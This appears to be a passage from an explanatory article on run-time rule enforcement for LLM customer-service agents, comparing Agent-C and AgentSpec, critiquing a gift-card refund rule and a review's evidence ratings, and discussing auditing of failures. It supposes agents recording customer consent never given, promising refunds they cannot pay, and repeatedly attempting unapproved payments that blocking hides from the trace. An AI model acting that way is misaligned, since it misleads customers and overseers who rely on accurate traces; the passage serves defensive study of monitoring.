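The language-model judge doubled compliance but more than halved the share of tasks completed properly. AgentSpec, a rival system, completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7% compared with 35.8%. AgentSpec's result depends partly on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policy into its rules. Agent-C was also slower than using no safeguard, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 333.

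### What 100% covers

Agent-C scores 100% by design, because the software blocks every call that breaks its rules. The tests confirm that the program works as intended, but an agent that makes no calls at all also scores 100%. The rules cover only tool calls, not what the agent writes to customers, so an agent could promise a refund it cannot pay.

The figure also depends on the rules that people encoded. τ-bench's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues encode this as

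```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

and call it a faithful translation. But the second line tests only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card". It does not test whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. The refund tool may check this itself, but if it doesn't, a refund to a stranger's gift card would count as following the policy.

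Some of the policies require the customer's explicit consent. In the tests, the model records consent in the trace by calling a tool, so if it misunderstands the customer, it could record consent the customer never gave. For large refunds, the shop should have the manager's own software write the trace entry.

### How certain the evidence is

In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues give a certainty rating of "very low" to the claim that run-time enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains, for which they cite Agent-C and AgentSpec as evidence. In the GRADE system they use, this rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially. Six of the field's eight other main claims get the same rating, usually because they rest on one study in a narrow setting. The other two, both rated "moderate", are that no agent scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark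 and that language models write grammatically correct temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

The ratings may even be too high. Under GRADE, observational evidence normally starts at "low", but Dantas and colleagues start every claim at "high" and mark it down from there, because they consider benchmark tests closer to controlled studies.

One person chose the review's studies. When the team repeated the search four months later, they found only 13 of the 38, along with ten earlier papers that the original search had missed and all three screeners judged eligible. The review also lists the time Agent-C adds as "not quantified", although Kamath and colleagues report it.

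Dantas and colleagues also cite one study in which blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. Agent-C's results on the same kind of customer-service task were far better, perhaps because it requests a permitted call to replace the one it blocks. But the models and rules also differed, so the comparison doesn't establish why. A shop that installs such software should therefore measure how many customers get the right outcome, as well as how many bad calls it blocks.

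### Finding the step that went wrong

When an agent fails, explicit steps make it easier to find where it first departed from the instructions. Every tutor turn in Jin's script has one expected behaviour, so a reviewer can identify turn 7 as the point where the tutor wrongly rejected "more". A reviewer can't do this with the sentence about common sense, because it doesn't specify any steps.

But the first breach of a rule is not always the cause of the failure. Suppose a faulty look-up tool reports the price of one item, $310, as the total of the $620 order:

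| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. look up the order total | $310 (should be $620) |
| 2. check the customer's identity | confirmed |
| 3. refund the order | $620 paid without approval |

A checker with access to the database flags step 3. An auditor who stops there will blame the model and perhaps rewrite its prompt, while the look-up tool keeps returning wrong totals. To test whether step 1 was the cause, the shop can correct that step's result and rerun the agent from there. If the agent now asks the manager, the look-up was probably at fault. Because a model may act differently each time, the shop should run the test several times with each total, wrong and right.

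This test needs a record of what each tool returned, as well as the list of calls. Agent-C's traces contain the inputs and outputs of every call and the relevant facts from the database, so an auditor could see the $310 figure. None of these studies asked reviewers to trace failures under prose and under formal instructions, so it is unclear how much time the structure would save them.

Enforcement can also hide faults. The trace that Agent-C checks contains only the calls it allowed, so an agent that tried five times to pay without approval before asking the manager can leave the same trace as one that asked straight away. The shop should log rejected calls separately, with the rule that stopped each one. Repeated rejections under the same rule could mean that the model is misapplying the policy, or that the rule is blocking refunds the shop owes.
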